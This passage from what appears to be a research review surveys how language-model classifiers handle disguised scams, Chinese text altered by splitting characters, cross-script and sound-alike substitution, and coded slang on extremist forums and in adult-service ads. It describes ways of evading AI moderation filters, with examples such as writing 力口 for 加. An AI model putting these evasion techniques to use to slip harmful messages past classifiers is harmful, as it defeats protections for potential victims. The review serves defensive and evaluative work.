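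Calling such a message harmless may therefore be reasonable given the evidence the model had. Some of the fall in GPT-3.5's recall probably reflects missing information that better language understanding would not recover. The rewrites by Hasan and colleagues are a fairer test in this respect because GPT-4o had to keep every request.

Test sets can hide a model's tendency to raise false alarms if their harmless messages are easy to tell apart from scams, as happened in the older fraud-call tests. In the 2024 paper, the sample harmless message in the recruitment category is a colleague's note about scheduling a meeting. The models would probably have raised more false alarms if the harmless set had contained more real job offers.

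Experts often cannot tell from the text alone whether a message is a scam. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,742 items from Reddit, Google Images and paid volunteers. They labelled 802 of them (29%) "uncertain" because even expert annotators could not decide without details such as the sender's address or the context of a link. In a security company's collection of 59,991 samples, the share was 33%.

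The models tended not to abstain in this way. With a simple prompt, OpenAI's o1 performed best, catching 92% of the scams but labelling only 23% of the uncertain items as uncertain.

Even without a language model, fraudsters write scams that look innocent at the start. In a "wrong number" scam, the first message appears to be meant for somebody else and can be identical to an honest mistake. The sender brings up money only after a friendly conversation. Lu and Butler found that every model they tested missed this type most often. In their data, scams that try to start a conversation grew by about 100% a year, compared with 57% for scams built around a link. Some of that growth may come from people reporting scams more often.

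Several kinds of information beyond the message could settle these cases:

- the real sending address or number, and whether other people have reported it
- where the links lead
- whether the named company knows the sender and is really offering the job or loan
- whether the recipient has dealt with the sender before
- what the sender asks for later in the conversation
- who controls the account that would receive the money

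Police may be better able to find this out than a phone company's filter, because they can compare reports from different victims and ask a bank about an account. Some newer systems gather some of this information automatically. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a system that combines checks on the sender with a running summary of the conversation. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) describes an agent that judges suspicious websites by their text, screenshots, user reviews and domain-name records.

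Giving a model more information can make it miss more scams. Topcuoglu and colleagues added a safety verdict for each link to the prompt. For Llama 3.1 70B, precision on scams rose from 0.61 to 0.75, but recall fell from 0.92 to 0.68. GPT-4 Turbo's recall fell from 0.83 to 0.11. The models may have treated the absence of a bad verdict as evidence that a message was safe.

Link checkers have no record of most scam links. Lu and Butler looked up 31,288 links from scam messages on VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of more than 70 security products. VirusTotal had never analysed 22,344 of them. No product flagged 64% of the rest as malicious.

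### Scam Shield

In *Scam Shield*, Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) at Virginia Tech followed their experiment with a defence that combined voting with adversarial training. Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacked texts so that it learns to recognise them.

Each message first goes to four conventional machine-learning classifiers, which are much faster than a language model. If all four agree on a label, the system uses that label. If they disagree, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B classifies the message. If Llama's reply contains neither "yes" nor "no", the system uses the majority vote of the four classifiers, and one of them breaks any tie.

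To train Llama, Chang and colleagues expanded 5,000 messages to 20,000 by swapping synonyms, deleting random words and shuffling sentences. They also had a language model reword scams. They used LoRA to train a small set of added parameters, equal to about 0.1% of the number in the model.

| System, tested on reworded scams | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, few-shot | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
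| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuned Llama with voting | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Voting also cut the time to process 1,200 messages on a laptop from 2,296 seconds to 995. In the example of 100,000 messages, the full system would catch 850 of the 1,000 frauds. It would also raise about 4,400 false alarms, roughly half as many as GPT-3.5, so about five in six of its alerts would still be false.

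These strong results probably overstate how well Scam Shield would work against a new attacker. The test set is the team's own 2024 dataset, and the training messages came from the same websites and were reworded using nearly the same instructions. The fine-tuned model may therefore have learned to recognise the style produced by one rewording prompt. A fraudster who uses another prompt, or writes by hand, could produce messages in a quite different style.

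The two datasets may even share messages. The paper's sample of harmless training data is identical to the sample harmless message in the 2024 paper. One shared message would not affect the scores, but it is unclear how many others appear in both sets.

The conventional classifiers' results also suggest that the test messages closely resembled the training messages. K-nearest neighbours, which labels a message by finding the most similar messages in its training data, scored 0.86 on its own, almost as high as the fine-tuned Llama. Such a simple method would be unlikely to do so well otherwise.

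Chang and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model on two other datasets, both general spam collections, where it scored 0.88 and 0.82. These scores show that the model has some ability to handle unfamiliar messages, but they are little evidence of how well it handles rewording.

The comparison with GPT-3.5 is also less favourable to fine-tuned Llama than it appears. *Scam Shield* reports an accuracy of 0.78 for GPT-3.5 on the reworded scams, while the earlier paper reports 0.83 on what seems to be the same test. The earlier figure is probably right, because the precision and recall reported with it produce the F1 score given in both papers, and those in *Scam Shield* do not. If so, fine-tuned Llama without voting leads by four points instead of nine.

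### How much voting can add

Voting only helps when the classifiers make different mistakes. Topcuoglu and colleagues tried every combination of their language models, and none beat the best single model with a simple prompt.

Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, trained a small encoder, DistilBERT, and a much simpler classifier based on word frequencies. Both scored above 98% on ordinary emails but only about 64% on 275 emails altered by attack programs. They were both wrong on the same 75 altered emails, and each was wrong on about 25 more that the other got right. These figures imply that even always picking the right classifier when the two disagreed would get only 200 of the 275 emails right, or 73%.

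Most of their errors were false alarms. DistilBERT still caught 91% of the altered phishing emails, but it also flagged 76% of the harmless ones. The test is slightly odd because attack programs had altered the harmless emails too, and honest senders have no reason to disguise their mail. The altered emails also came from a different collection than the training data, so unfamiliar text may account for some of the drop.

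### When more training makes a classifier easier to fool

Fine-tuning on scams sometimes helps. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), small fine-tuned models did better on average than GPT-4o and Gemini on a set of scam-response tasks. But when Lu and Butler tested a version of Mistral that its developers had fine-tuned on synthetic fraud transcripts, it flagged 60.2% of the harmless texts.

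Fine-tuned classifiers can also do worse on text from a new source. Topcuoglu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on their own scam data, and it scored 0.59 on a held-out part of that data but only 0.39 on the security company's samples. Llama 3.1 70B, which they prompted without fine-tuning, scored 0.61 and 0.60 on the same two sets.

More varied training data is a remedy that doesn't suit every model. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) trained three models either on emails from the energy company Enron alone or on a mixture of three collections. With the mixture, Gemma 2 9B reached an F1 of 0.91. Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in Scam Shield, reached 0.66, down from 0.78 when trained and tested on Enron emails alone. The mixed test was harder, which explains part of Llama's drop but not why Gemma did so well on it.

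A classifier can become more accurate and less robust at the same time. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise biased text. They trained some models only on a small set of examples of the target bias, and trained others first on 12,000 examples of a related bias. They then used two attack programs to try to change the models' answers by replacing words with near-synonyms.

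The extra training raised GPT-2's accuracy on gender bias from 76.3% to 79.1%, but the attacks also overturned a larger share of its correct answers, up from 39.7% to 47.8%. Accuracy under attack therefore fell from 46.0% to 41.3%, so a developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would have chosen the more vulnerable model.

Most of the smaller models became easier to attack after the extra training, but the results for larger ones were mixed. Phi-2 and Gemma 2B became harder to attack but less accurate on political bias, and the opposite happened on hate speech. These models are small by current standards, and the task was not fraud detection, so the effect may not be the same size in a modern scam classifier.

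Turbal and colleagues also tried adversarial training, by making attacked texts 10% of the training data for a BERT model that learned the three kinds of bias in turn. After the model had learned all three, one of the attack programs overturned 26.4% of its correct answers on gender bias, compared with 33.1% without adversarial training. Accuracy on texts that weren't attacked fell by two points. On hate speech, however, the share of correct answers overturned rose from 21.6% to 25.3%.

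## Chinese text written with disguised characters

Chinese script gives writers more ways to disguise a message than an alphabet does. They can replace a character with something that looks or sounds like it. The result looks odd on the page, unlike coded vocabulary, but Chinese readers can usually work out what it means.

Spammers were disguising Chinese characters before the current language models existed. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Detect Camouflaged Spam Content via StoneSkipping*, built a detector that used similarities in characters' shape or sound to find spam in Chinese text messages and reviews. Most later research has dealt with insults and hate speech on social media.

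### Disguise by shape and by sound

Most Chinese characters combine smaller components, which often hint at the meaning or the pronunciation. *The Impact of Visual Information in Chinese Characters* (Wu, Stratos and Xu, 2024) gives the example of 花 (huā, "flower"). Its top part means "herb", and its bottom part, 化, is pronounced huà.

A writer can disguise a character by writing its parts as separate characters. The character 加 (jiā, "add") consists of 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"), and a person reading 力口 in a sentence about arithmetic will recognize it as 加 written wide. A computer stores 加 as a single code with no trace of its parts, and 力口 as two unrelated codes. A language model receives only these codes, grouped into tokens, so its input is closer to "strength mouth" than to "add".

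Models learn some facts about character components, probably from text that discusses them. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to list the components of characters in order, it got the first right 58% of the time but the second only 6%. Newer models may do better, though *Phun-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models handle Chinese pronunciation, still describes such failures as frequent.

Chinese text can be disguised by sound because many characters share a syllable. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cloak!*, linked the characters that sound alike, ignoring tone and some regional differences, among the 3,613 different characters in a set of social media posts. This produced more than 140,000 links, or dozens per character. Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, give a harmless example: writing 李姐 (lǐ jiě, "Miss Li") for 理解 (lǐ jiě, "understand"). "I don't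 Miss Li" makes no sense as written, but it sounds like "I don't understand" when read aloud in Chinese.

A model that works from codes can make this connection only if it has learned from written text how characters sound, and many models have learned this badly. *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (2026) tested models from the Qwen2.5 series on choosing between two characters by their sound, where guessing would score 50%. The models were right 56% to 79% of the time when the two pronunciations had nothing in common, and 51% to 56% when only the tone differed.

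### Earlier tests with sound-alikes

In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) made two sets of disguised copies of 4,582 social media posts, half of which were offensive. A program replaced about 30% of the characters with sound-alikes in one set and replaced words with emoji in the other. With a Chinese prompt, GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell from 0.796 on the original posts to 0.727 on the sound-alike copies and 0.754 on the emoji copies.

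The program took its sound-alikes from a dictionary, so they were probably more predictable than the ones people invent. Guo and colleagues therefore collected 500 real comments from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, in which users had replaced characters with similar-sounding characters, letters or digits. Half were offensive. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an F1 of 0.672 and missed 114 of the 250 offensive comments. GPT-4o missed 141 but wrongly flagged only 6 of the harmless ones. The comments have no undisguised versions for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the misses the disguise caused.

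Asking for step-by-step reasoning made detection worse, with GPT-4o's recall falling from 44% to 37%. In one case, GPT-4o and a Qwen model both misread an insult disguised with similar-sounding characters as a neutral remark about a building sheltered from the wind, and used their reasoning to explain that misreading at some length.

The harmless half of the set matters too, because people also write sound-alikes such as 李姐 for fun or pick the wrong character while typing. A classifier that treats every sound-alike as a sign of bad intent will flag many jokes and typos.

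*Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of disguise on about 2,500 offensive posts. GPT-4o caught 81% of the plain posts, 74% of those with split characters, 67% of those with look-alike characters and 49% of those with sound-alikes. The researchers prompted the models to mark a sentence as harmless if its meaning was unclear and it contained no insult, which may explain some of the misses.

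### How SinoGlyphBench works

These tests don't show whether it matters which part of a post the writer disguises. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SinoGlyphBench*, a benchmark published in September 2026, tested this for disguise by shape. They took 980 posts from three existing collections, including the ones by Guo, Yang and their colleagues, and gave each post one of four labels:

- Hostile posts attack a social group, such as people of one region, gender or nationality.
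- Abusive posts contain insults, threats or harassment that don't target a group.
- Benign posts do no harm, and include those that quote or criticise offensive language.
- Context-dependent posts are too unclear to label reliably.

Hostile and abusive posts count as harmful. A miss is a harmful post that the model labels benign or context-dependent, or for which it gives no usable label. A false alarm is a benign or context-dependent post that the model labels hostile or abusive.

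Annotators marked the decisive words in each post, such as the insult or the name of the group it attacks. The researchers then made versions with disguised characters in those words, in the rest of the post, or in both. One method splits a character into its components, so that 加 becomes 力口. The other, cross-script substitution, replaces the components with similar-looking symbols from other scripts, such as the Japanese カ and ロ.

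In many posts, one part has more alterable characters than the other. Altering a long background might do more damage than altering a short insult simply because more of the text changes. For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues selected a strict panel of 157 posts in which both parts had the same number of alterable characters.

Wang and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 12 received the posts as text, and the ten that accept images also received them as pictures of text. They compared each answer with the same model's answer to the original post under the same conditions, which gave 176,916 matched pairs.

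The prompt instructed each model to copy out the visible text, work out the intended message and summarise its meaning before choosing a label. Even the standard version therefore gave the models a clue that the intended message might differ from the visible text. A classifier that only has to output a label might do worse.

In two of the three collections, people or programs had already disguised most of the "original" posts. For those posts, the benchmark measures the effect of adding a second disguise.

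To check that people could still read the altered characters, two annotators looked at 572 of them one at a time, without context. They named the right character in 99.13% of 1,144 attempts. This is good evidence for the split characters, which they got right 99.08% of the time. The evidence is weaker for the cross-script ones, even though they got all of them right, because the overall rate implies that only about 30 of the 572 forms were cross-script. Reading a whole disguised sentence is a different task, since the reader has context to help but must also notice where one altered character ends and the next begins.

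### What the disguise did

On average, misses rose by 6.1 percentage points and false alarms by 4.7, while accuracy on the four labels fell by 5.0 points. Of the decisions the models got right on the original posts, 75.7% stayed correct.

| Part disguised | Fall in accuracy (points) | Correct decisions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive words | 4.4 | 77.3% |
| Background | 2.1 | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 | 68.3% |
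| Average | 5.0 | 75.7% |

Disguising the decisive words did more damage than disguising the background, and the gap hardly changed when Wang and colleagues adjusted for the share of characters altered. Disguising both was much worse, raising misses by 12.5 points. The average increase across the three versions, each with a third of the comparisons, was 6.1 points, so the other two increases add up to less than 6 points. Disguising both is probably worse because a model can often infer a disguised insult from a plain sentence around it, or spot a plain insult in a disguised sentence, but has few clues when everything is disguised.

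False alarms, by contrast, rose by about 5 points whether the disguise was in the decisive words or in the background. Odd-looking characters seem to make models somewhat more likely to flag a text, wherever they appear in it. Yang and colleagues' results also suggest this. Mixing traditional characters into posts written in simplified ones, which barely affects readability, raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 81% to 94%. They did not test whether the mixing also raised false alarms, but it might well do so for people who ordinarily mix the two scripts.

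The models differed far more than the averages suggest. These are results for five of them on the strict panel, given as text with both parts disguised:

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Correct decisions kept: split characters | Correct decisions kept: cross-script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.2% | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 69.4% | 88.2% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.0% | 83.0% | 66.7% |
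| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.6% | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 66.2% | 51.9% | 43.3% |

Gemini and the Chinese model Intern-S1-Pro scored almost the same on the original posts. After the posts were disguised, Gemini kept nearly all its correct decisions, while Intern-S1-Pro lost about half. A buyer who compared them only on ordinary text would have missed this difference. Each percentage in the last two columns is based on only about 100 decisions, so a gap of a few points could be chance, but this one is far too large for that.

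Gemini's result also shows that the problem isn't inherent in language models, because at least one model can use the information in the text to read split characters.

### Why accuracy fell so little

It seems odd that models could lose a quarter of their correct decisions while accuracy fell by only 5 points. The two figures measure different things. The 75.7% is what Wang and colleagues call conditioned accuracy:

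conditioned accuracy = answers right both before and after the disguise / answers right before it

Suppose a model labels 65 of 100 original posts correctly, which is about the average for text on the strict panel. After the disguise it keeps 75.7% of those 65, or about 49, and loses about 16. But its accuracy only falls to 60%. The other 11 correct answers must come from posts that it got wrong before:

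65 − 16 + 11 = 60

So the answers for 27 of the 100 posts changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but ordinary accuracy shows only the net change of 5. Tran's edits to science questions had the same effect on a smaller scale.

The 65% is only an example. Across all 176,916 pairs, the results for the four labels imply a starting accuracy of about 50%. At that accuracy, the models lost about 12 correct answers per 100 and gained about 7.

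Most of the gains probably don't reflect better understanding. Accuracy on the context-dependent posts rose from 5.9% to 10.1% after the disguise, probably because a post looks ambiguous when a model can't read it, and "context-dependent" happens to be the correct label. For a police force, labelling more jokes correctly doesn't make up for missing threats that the classifier flagged before the disguise.

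The models' transcriptions suggest that many correct labels were lucky guesses. About 45% of the labels on disguised posts were correct, but the model also copied the text and recovered the message accurately in only 30% of cases. A third of the correct labels therefore came with an error in copying or interpretation. This may overstate the problem, because a model that replaced 力口 with 加 while copying could have been marked wrong even if it had interpreted the text correctly.

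The loss of a quarter of correct decisions may also overstate the effect of the disguise, since some answers change between runs anyway. Wang and colleagues used the least random setting where they could, but they don't report how often answers to the original texts changed between runs. Such random changes lower conditioned accuracy but should mostly cancel out in the figures for accuracy, misses and false alarms, so those are safer measures of the damage.

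### Warnings and pictures

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that the text may contain disguised characters. Wang and colleagues tried this with a prompt that listed the kinds of disguise to expect and said that disguise is not in itself a violation. They also tried giving the models a picture of the text, which a program can produce from the characters. The table shows the average share of correct decisions that the models kept on the strict panel.

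| Input | Split characters | Cross-script |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.6% | 76.2% |
| Text with warning | 84.6% | 77.6% |
| Picture | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Picture with warning | 79.6% | 81.7% |

The warning added only 1 to 1.5 points on average. It helped some models much more when both parts were disguised. The share of correct decisions that GPT-5.5 kept on cross-script text rose from 66.7% to 76.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's share fell from 62.8% to 58.1%. A police force would have to test the warning on its own model before relying on it.

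Showing the models text as pictures helped with cross-script text but hurt with split characters. This is plausible because the Japanese カ and the Chinese 力 have different codes but look almost identical, while a picture of 力口 still shows the two halves as separate characters. The text figures cover all 12 models and the picture figures only ten, but the pattern is the same without the two text-only models.

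The choice of font can also affect results. In a smaller test on two Intern models, switching from a plain font to a serif font cut the share of correct decisions the models kept on fully disguised cross-script text from 76.5% to 63.3%. With a different prompt and split characters, the same switch raised the share from 60.9% to 68.7%. It would be hard to choose a font in advance on this evidence.

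### Adding the pronunciation

Giving the model the text in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, can remove disguises based on sound. For example, 李姐 and 理解 both become "li jie". But pinyin also removes many real distinctions between words, so the prompt has to include the original text too.

In Xiao and colleagues' figures, adding pinyin had mixed effects on GPT-4o, although they concluded that it made every model worse. With the Chinese prompt, pinyin raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 on sound-alikes from 0.727 to 0.741 but lowered it on the original posts from 0.796 to 0.763. Three much smaller models did get worse on the sound-alikes.

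Guo and colleagues found a larger benefit from pinyin on real comments. GPT-4o's recall rose from 44% to 50%, so it still missed half of the offensive comments, and its false alarms rose from 6 to 9 out of 250. The two experiments suggest that pinyin helps stronger models with disguised text but somewhat worsens their performance on ordinary text.

### Training on disguised examples

Fine-tuning a model on a few disguised posts can make it catch many more of them without teaching it to read the disguised text. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on ten examples. It then caught more than 95% of the posts for each of the three kinds of disguise they tried, up from between 51% and 73%. But it also flagged 30.6% of harmless posts, up from 2.7%.

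Putting examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's detection rate for one kind of disguise from 51% to 92%, while false alarms rose only to 4.0%. But when native speakers checked a sample of its explanations, they found that it had misread between 30% and 73% of the posts, depending on the disguise. The harmless posts in this test also appear to have been undisguised. A model that had simply learned to flag odd characters would therefore do very well on the test, but it would also wrongly flag harmless posts that use spellings such as 李姐.

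### Restoring the original words

Ma and colleagues tried to undo the disguise before classification. Their program picks out every stretch of a post that sounds like an entry in a list of known insults. This does not work on its own because it also picks out harmless words, such as the word for "clean", which sounds close to a word for an internet troll.

A language model therefore checks each match. It calculates how probable the whole sentence is as written and how probable it would be with the suspected insult restored:

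score = log P(restored sentence) − log P(sentence as written)

A score above zero means the insult fits the sentence better than the innocent word does. The program restores the word with the highest score and then recalculates the other scores, because one restored word can make the next one easier to recognise.

On ToxiCloakCN posts with sound-alike characters, only 10% of the matching step's changes restored the correct character. Adding the language model's check raised this to 90% but lowered recall from 78% to 64%. The full method's sentence-level F1 was 0.70, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o when it was simply asked to correct the text.

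The comparison overstates how well the method works, because its list of insults came from the same source as the words disguised for the test. The method would miss a new insult or a split character. It may also work less well on fraud than on abuse, since scams consist largely of ordinary words such as "account" and "refund", and a list of those would match many harmless messages.

Ma and colleagues say that a person should review everything the program flags. They also worry about censorship, and they require users to get permission, which they promise not to give government agencies. A police force that wanted to use this method would presumably have to build its own version.

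### How far the results apply to police text

The labels are a weakness of SinoGlyphBench. Two annotators independently labelled all 980 posts, but their agreement was only 0.33 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Guo and colleagues' three annotators reached 0.82 on a similar measure, though they only had to decide whether a comment was offensive. Wang and colleagues reviewed the disagreements and settled on final labels, but some posts probably have no clearly correct label.

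This helps to explain the low accuracy on the original posts. The models gave the official label to 89% of the benign posts but to only 51% of the hostile ones and 30% of the abusive ones. Some of these errors, such as calling an abusive post hostile, are harmless in practice because either label would get the post flagged. The poor agreement is a good reason to distrust the absolute scores. It casts less doubt on how much the scores change when posts are disguised, because each post keeps the same label and random labelling errors would tend to hide an effect rather than create one.

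The prompt may have added to the misses, because the models were instructed to choose "benign" if they could recover no harmful meaning and saw no clear target. That rule is defensible for a social media company that doesn't want to delete posts it can't read. A police system using the same rule would classify unreadable messages as harmless, even though someone who deliberately makes a message unreadable to a machine may be the person the police are looking for.

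The posts most closely resemble what police see in threat and harassment cases. Misses on abusive posts, the category that includes threats against individuals, rose by 7.5 points, compared with 5.6 for hostile ones. The posts are less like fraud messages. Unlike someone sending abuse, a fraudster posing as a bank needs to look professional, and a message full of split characters would put off many victims. Fraudsters are therefore more likely to disguise a few decisive words than the whole text. In the benchmark, disguising only a few words lowered accuracy about half as much, although a filter that depends on those words could still miss the message.

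## Coded vocabulary in extremist forums and trafficking advertisements

Unlike a disguised Chinese character, a coded word has no original spelling to restore. Readers who don't know what its users mean by it will find a sentence containing it innocent or baffling.

*IYKYK* (De Kock, Riabi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Incels, a forum with a misogynistic ideology. In a post describing a film, a user refers to suicide and to a mass murder of women in the forum's slang. Llama 3.3 translated the reference to suicide as forming romantic relationships and the reference to mass murder as extreme emotional distress. The translation reads smoothly, so an analyst who didn't know the slang would have no reason to doubt it.

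### Why these words are harder than odd spelling

Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, picked 100 difficult messages from Discord chats about cybercrime and asked two open-weight OpenAI models to explain them. The models sometimes handled words broken up by brackets or digits well, but they often failed when a coded expression also had a plausible literal meaning. In one message, an everyday phrase stood for child sexual abuse material, but a model explained it literally. Wiktionary would often not have helped, since it lacked the relevant meaning of terms in 73 of the messages.

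Newer models show the same weakness. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, had two annotators mark coded language in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, where users often disguise sensitive words to get past moderation. With a short prompt, GPT-5.4 recognised 80% of the posts with altered spelling as coded, but only 56% of those that gave an existing word or sign a new meaning.

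Filtering training data may contribute to the problem. Developers commonly remove toxic text so that models won't learn to write it, but this also gives models little chance to learn the vocabulary of groups whose posts are removed. De Kock and colleagues make this argument but don't test it.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) ran a related test in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They took a small model whose training data had been filtered for toxicity and gave copies of it different text in the last stretch of training. They then checked how well a simple classifier could separate toxic from harmless comments using only each copy's internal representations. The classifier did worst with the copy that was given no added Reddit text. Adding only harmless Reddit sentences didn't help, but adding toxic ones did.

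The copy trained on toxic text also produced more of it. Wang, Finlayson and their colleagues avoided this by including toxic words in the model's input without training it to predict them. The model still had to predict the harmless words that followed, which required some understanding of the toxic ones. Copies trained this way recognised toxicity better than the copy with ordinary training, and did not produce more of it.

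*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models trained on more toxic text were easier to steer away from toxic output.

Both experiments concern openly toxic language, so they are only indirect evidence about coded words. Filters also let some extremist text through. *Beyond the pale* (2026) found right-wing extremist narratives in training data, but its detectors found no jihadist ones. If the detectors did not simply miss them, models may have learned some groups' vocabulary much better than others'.

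### Recognising a forum's own words

For *IYKYK*, de Kock and colleagues collected 19.4 million public posts from Incels and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They used a statistical method to select 3,050 words per forum that seemed typical of its users. Doctoral researchers in sociology who specialise in these groups then decided which words were in-group language. The team prompted seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, to make the same decision, and Llama 3.3 did best on both forums.

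The third column below shows the F1 of a program that calls every word in-group language, which follows from the word counts.

| Forum | In-group words among 3,050 candidates | F1 from flagging every word | Best model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incels | 1,401 | 63% | 80.0% |
| Stormfront | 399 | 23% | 64.4% |

The models appear to be better at incel vocabulary, but nearly half the Incels candidates were in-group words, so even flagging every candidate scores well. Incels users also build many of their words from a few recurring parts. Without the 570 words that contain one of these parts, the best F1 on Incels fell to 71.0%. Flagging every candidate would then score 50%, so some of that fall comes from the smaller share of in-group words.

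The shortest prompt contained only a definition of in-group language and the word itself. Adding the purpose of the research, the forum's name and ideology, and examples of what to count and what to leave out raised the best F1 by 9.5 points on Stormfront and 10.0 on Incels.

Adding posts that contained the word did not reliably raise F1 any further. For most models it increased recall but lowered precision. De Kock and colleagues suggest that this happens because the prompt identifies where the posts come from. A model is less likely to flag an ordinary word such as "permeated", which the experts rejected, when it appears alone than when it appears with ten posts from an extremist forum, which make it look like part of the group's language. The posts make the model more likely to accept any candidate, so it finds more of the real in-group words but also accepts more ordinary ones.

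Firoozfar and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they gave current models descriptions of 11 ways to encode a meaning. With these descriptions, GPT-5.4 found 62% of the individual coded expressions, up from 48%, but its precision fell from 79% to 71%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 gained less. Two older, narrower lists of encoding methods made GPT-5.4 less accurate at spotting coded posts than it was with no list.

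The gap was wider on 800 Chinese Google Maps reviews, where GPT-5.4 found 12% of the coded expressions without the descriptions and 36% with them. Models given the same prompt also differ in how they trade off precision and recall. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a benchmark of coded language in Chinese reviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall but lower precision, while a small Qwen model had the highest precision.

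### Supplying examples of use

Example posts help a model explain an in-group word much more than they help it recognise one. De Kock and colleagues had Llama 3.3 define 300 in-group words from each forum. Experts judged 44.7% of the Incels definitions correct when the model had the shortest prompt, and 90.3% when it had the full instructions and ten posts containing the word. The instructions account for some of that gain, but most of it appears to come from the posts.

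This is consistent with the loss of precision in the recognition test. Every word in the definition test was in-group language, so a model that had begun to label too many words as in-group could not produce false positives there.

On Stormfront, one post helped a great deal, but ten helped hardly more, with 73.5% of the definitions correct. Its users rely more on acronyms and symbols, and extra posts don't show what an acronym stands for unless someone spells it out. Examples can also mislead. One word doubles as a transphobic meme, but all ten posts used it literally.

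The conversation around a message also provides clues. When Okatsu and colleagues gave the larger OpenAI model the 20 messages before and after each difficult one, it explained 58 of 100 correctly, up from 37. Three graduate students given the same messages explained about five correctly on average. They reached 63 once they could read the whole channel, search the web and consult a language model.

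That last figure is probably too high, because the same students later agreed on the reference answers. They were also almost as confident in explanations that didn't match the reference (76 out of 100 on average) as in those that did (79).

For a police analyst, this suggests collecting examples of an unfamiliar term in use before asking a model what it means. This works best for established words, because a term that three people agreed on last week would appear in few posts. The statistical method in the preprint of *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) considered only words that more than 20 users had used, and ignored anything not written in letters. The recognition test did not cover number codes.

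IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, drafted plans in April 2026 for a programme to find specialised language in large collections of text, according to The Sociable's *US spy tech agency IARPA 'DECIPHER' program*. The programme's systems would also have to write glossaries from limited context.

### Further training on forum posts

A model can also learn directly from forum posts. In domain adaptation, developers continue a model's general training on text from the field where they will use it, then fine-tune it on labelled examples. De Kock and colleagues did this with XLM-T, a small encoder already trained on social media. They hid words in about nine million posts from each forum and trained the encoder to fill them in. They then fine-tuned it on 2,650 labelled English texts, mostly jihadist or alt-right, to rate how radical a text was on a six-level scale.

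Training on both forums raised macro-F1 on that task by 3.6 points, to 60.0%. The largest gain, 5.2 points to 62.1%, came from training on Incels posts alone while the encoder also learned to predict each text's ideology. On a second task, judging how urgently a text calls for intervention, the best gain was 4.4 points, to 69.0%.

Surprisingly, posts from a misogynist forum helped with jihadist and alt-right texts, which presumably contain little incel slang. De Kock and colleagues think that radical communities share some linguistic features. The encoder may also have benefited simply from training on more informal, hostile writing. They did not train a comparison model on ordinary forum posts, so the experiment can't separate these explanations and is weak evidence that the encoder learned the coded words themselves.

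The gains weren't universal either. Using Stormfront posts alone slightly lowered the score on the urgency task when the encoder was trained on no other task. The forum posts were mostly in English, and their effect on scores for French texts ranged from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 3.2.

### Linking adult-service advertisements

Advertisements for sexual services pose similar problems for general models. They are full of emojis, broken grammar and wording chosen to escape police attention. Some advertise people whom traffickers have forced or tricked into sex work, but many do not.

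In *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis*, Freeman, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge whether two advertisements came from the same poster, which can help investigators trace an operation across sites and phone numbers. Their data came from 240 million advertisements, collected between June 2020 and February 2025, with 19.8 million different texts.

Encoders trained from scratch on these texts outperformed fine-tuned versions of well-known encoders, especially on recall. Two general-purpose models for comparing texts, used without further training, did worse than a simple method based on word frequencies. Nearly all the advertisements were at most 64 tokens long, and a single graphics card was enough for training.

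The team also found that the model treated as similar many emojis that earlier reports had linked to drugs or commercial sex. It also treated some symbols missing from those reports as similar to these emojis, so the code may be wider than the reports showed or may have changed since. This similarity shows only that posters use the symbols in similar ways, so an investigator would still have to find out what each one means.

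Freeman and colleagues did not know who had written the advertisements, so they inferred it. They linked texts that had appeared with the same image, followed the chains of links, and assumed that each resulting group had one poster. They left out one enormous group, in which chains of shared text and images had probably joined many unrelated people. This is a sensible way to get a million labelled pairs, but it counts two people who copy the same photo as one poster, and one person who changes both photos and wording as two.

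Researchers often use phone numbers as labels for who posted an escort advertisement, as Saxena (2026) did in the doctoral thesis *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning*. Freeman and colleagues doubt such labels because earlier research found that text and phone numbers alone miss connections that images reveal.

### Finding deceptive job offers

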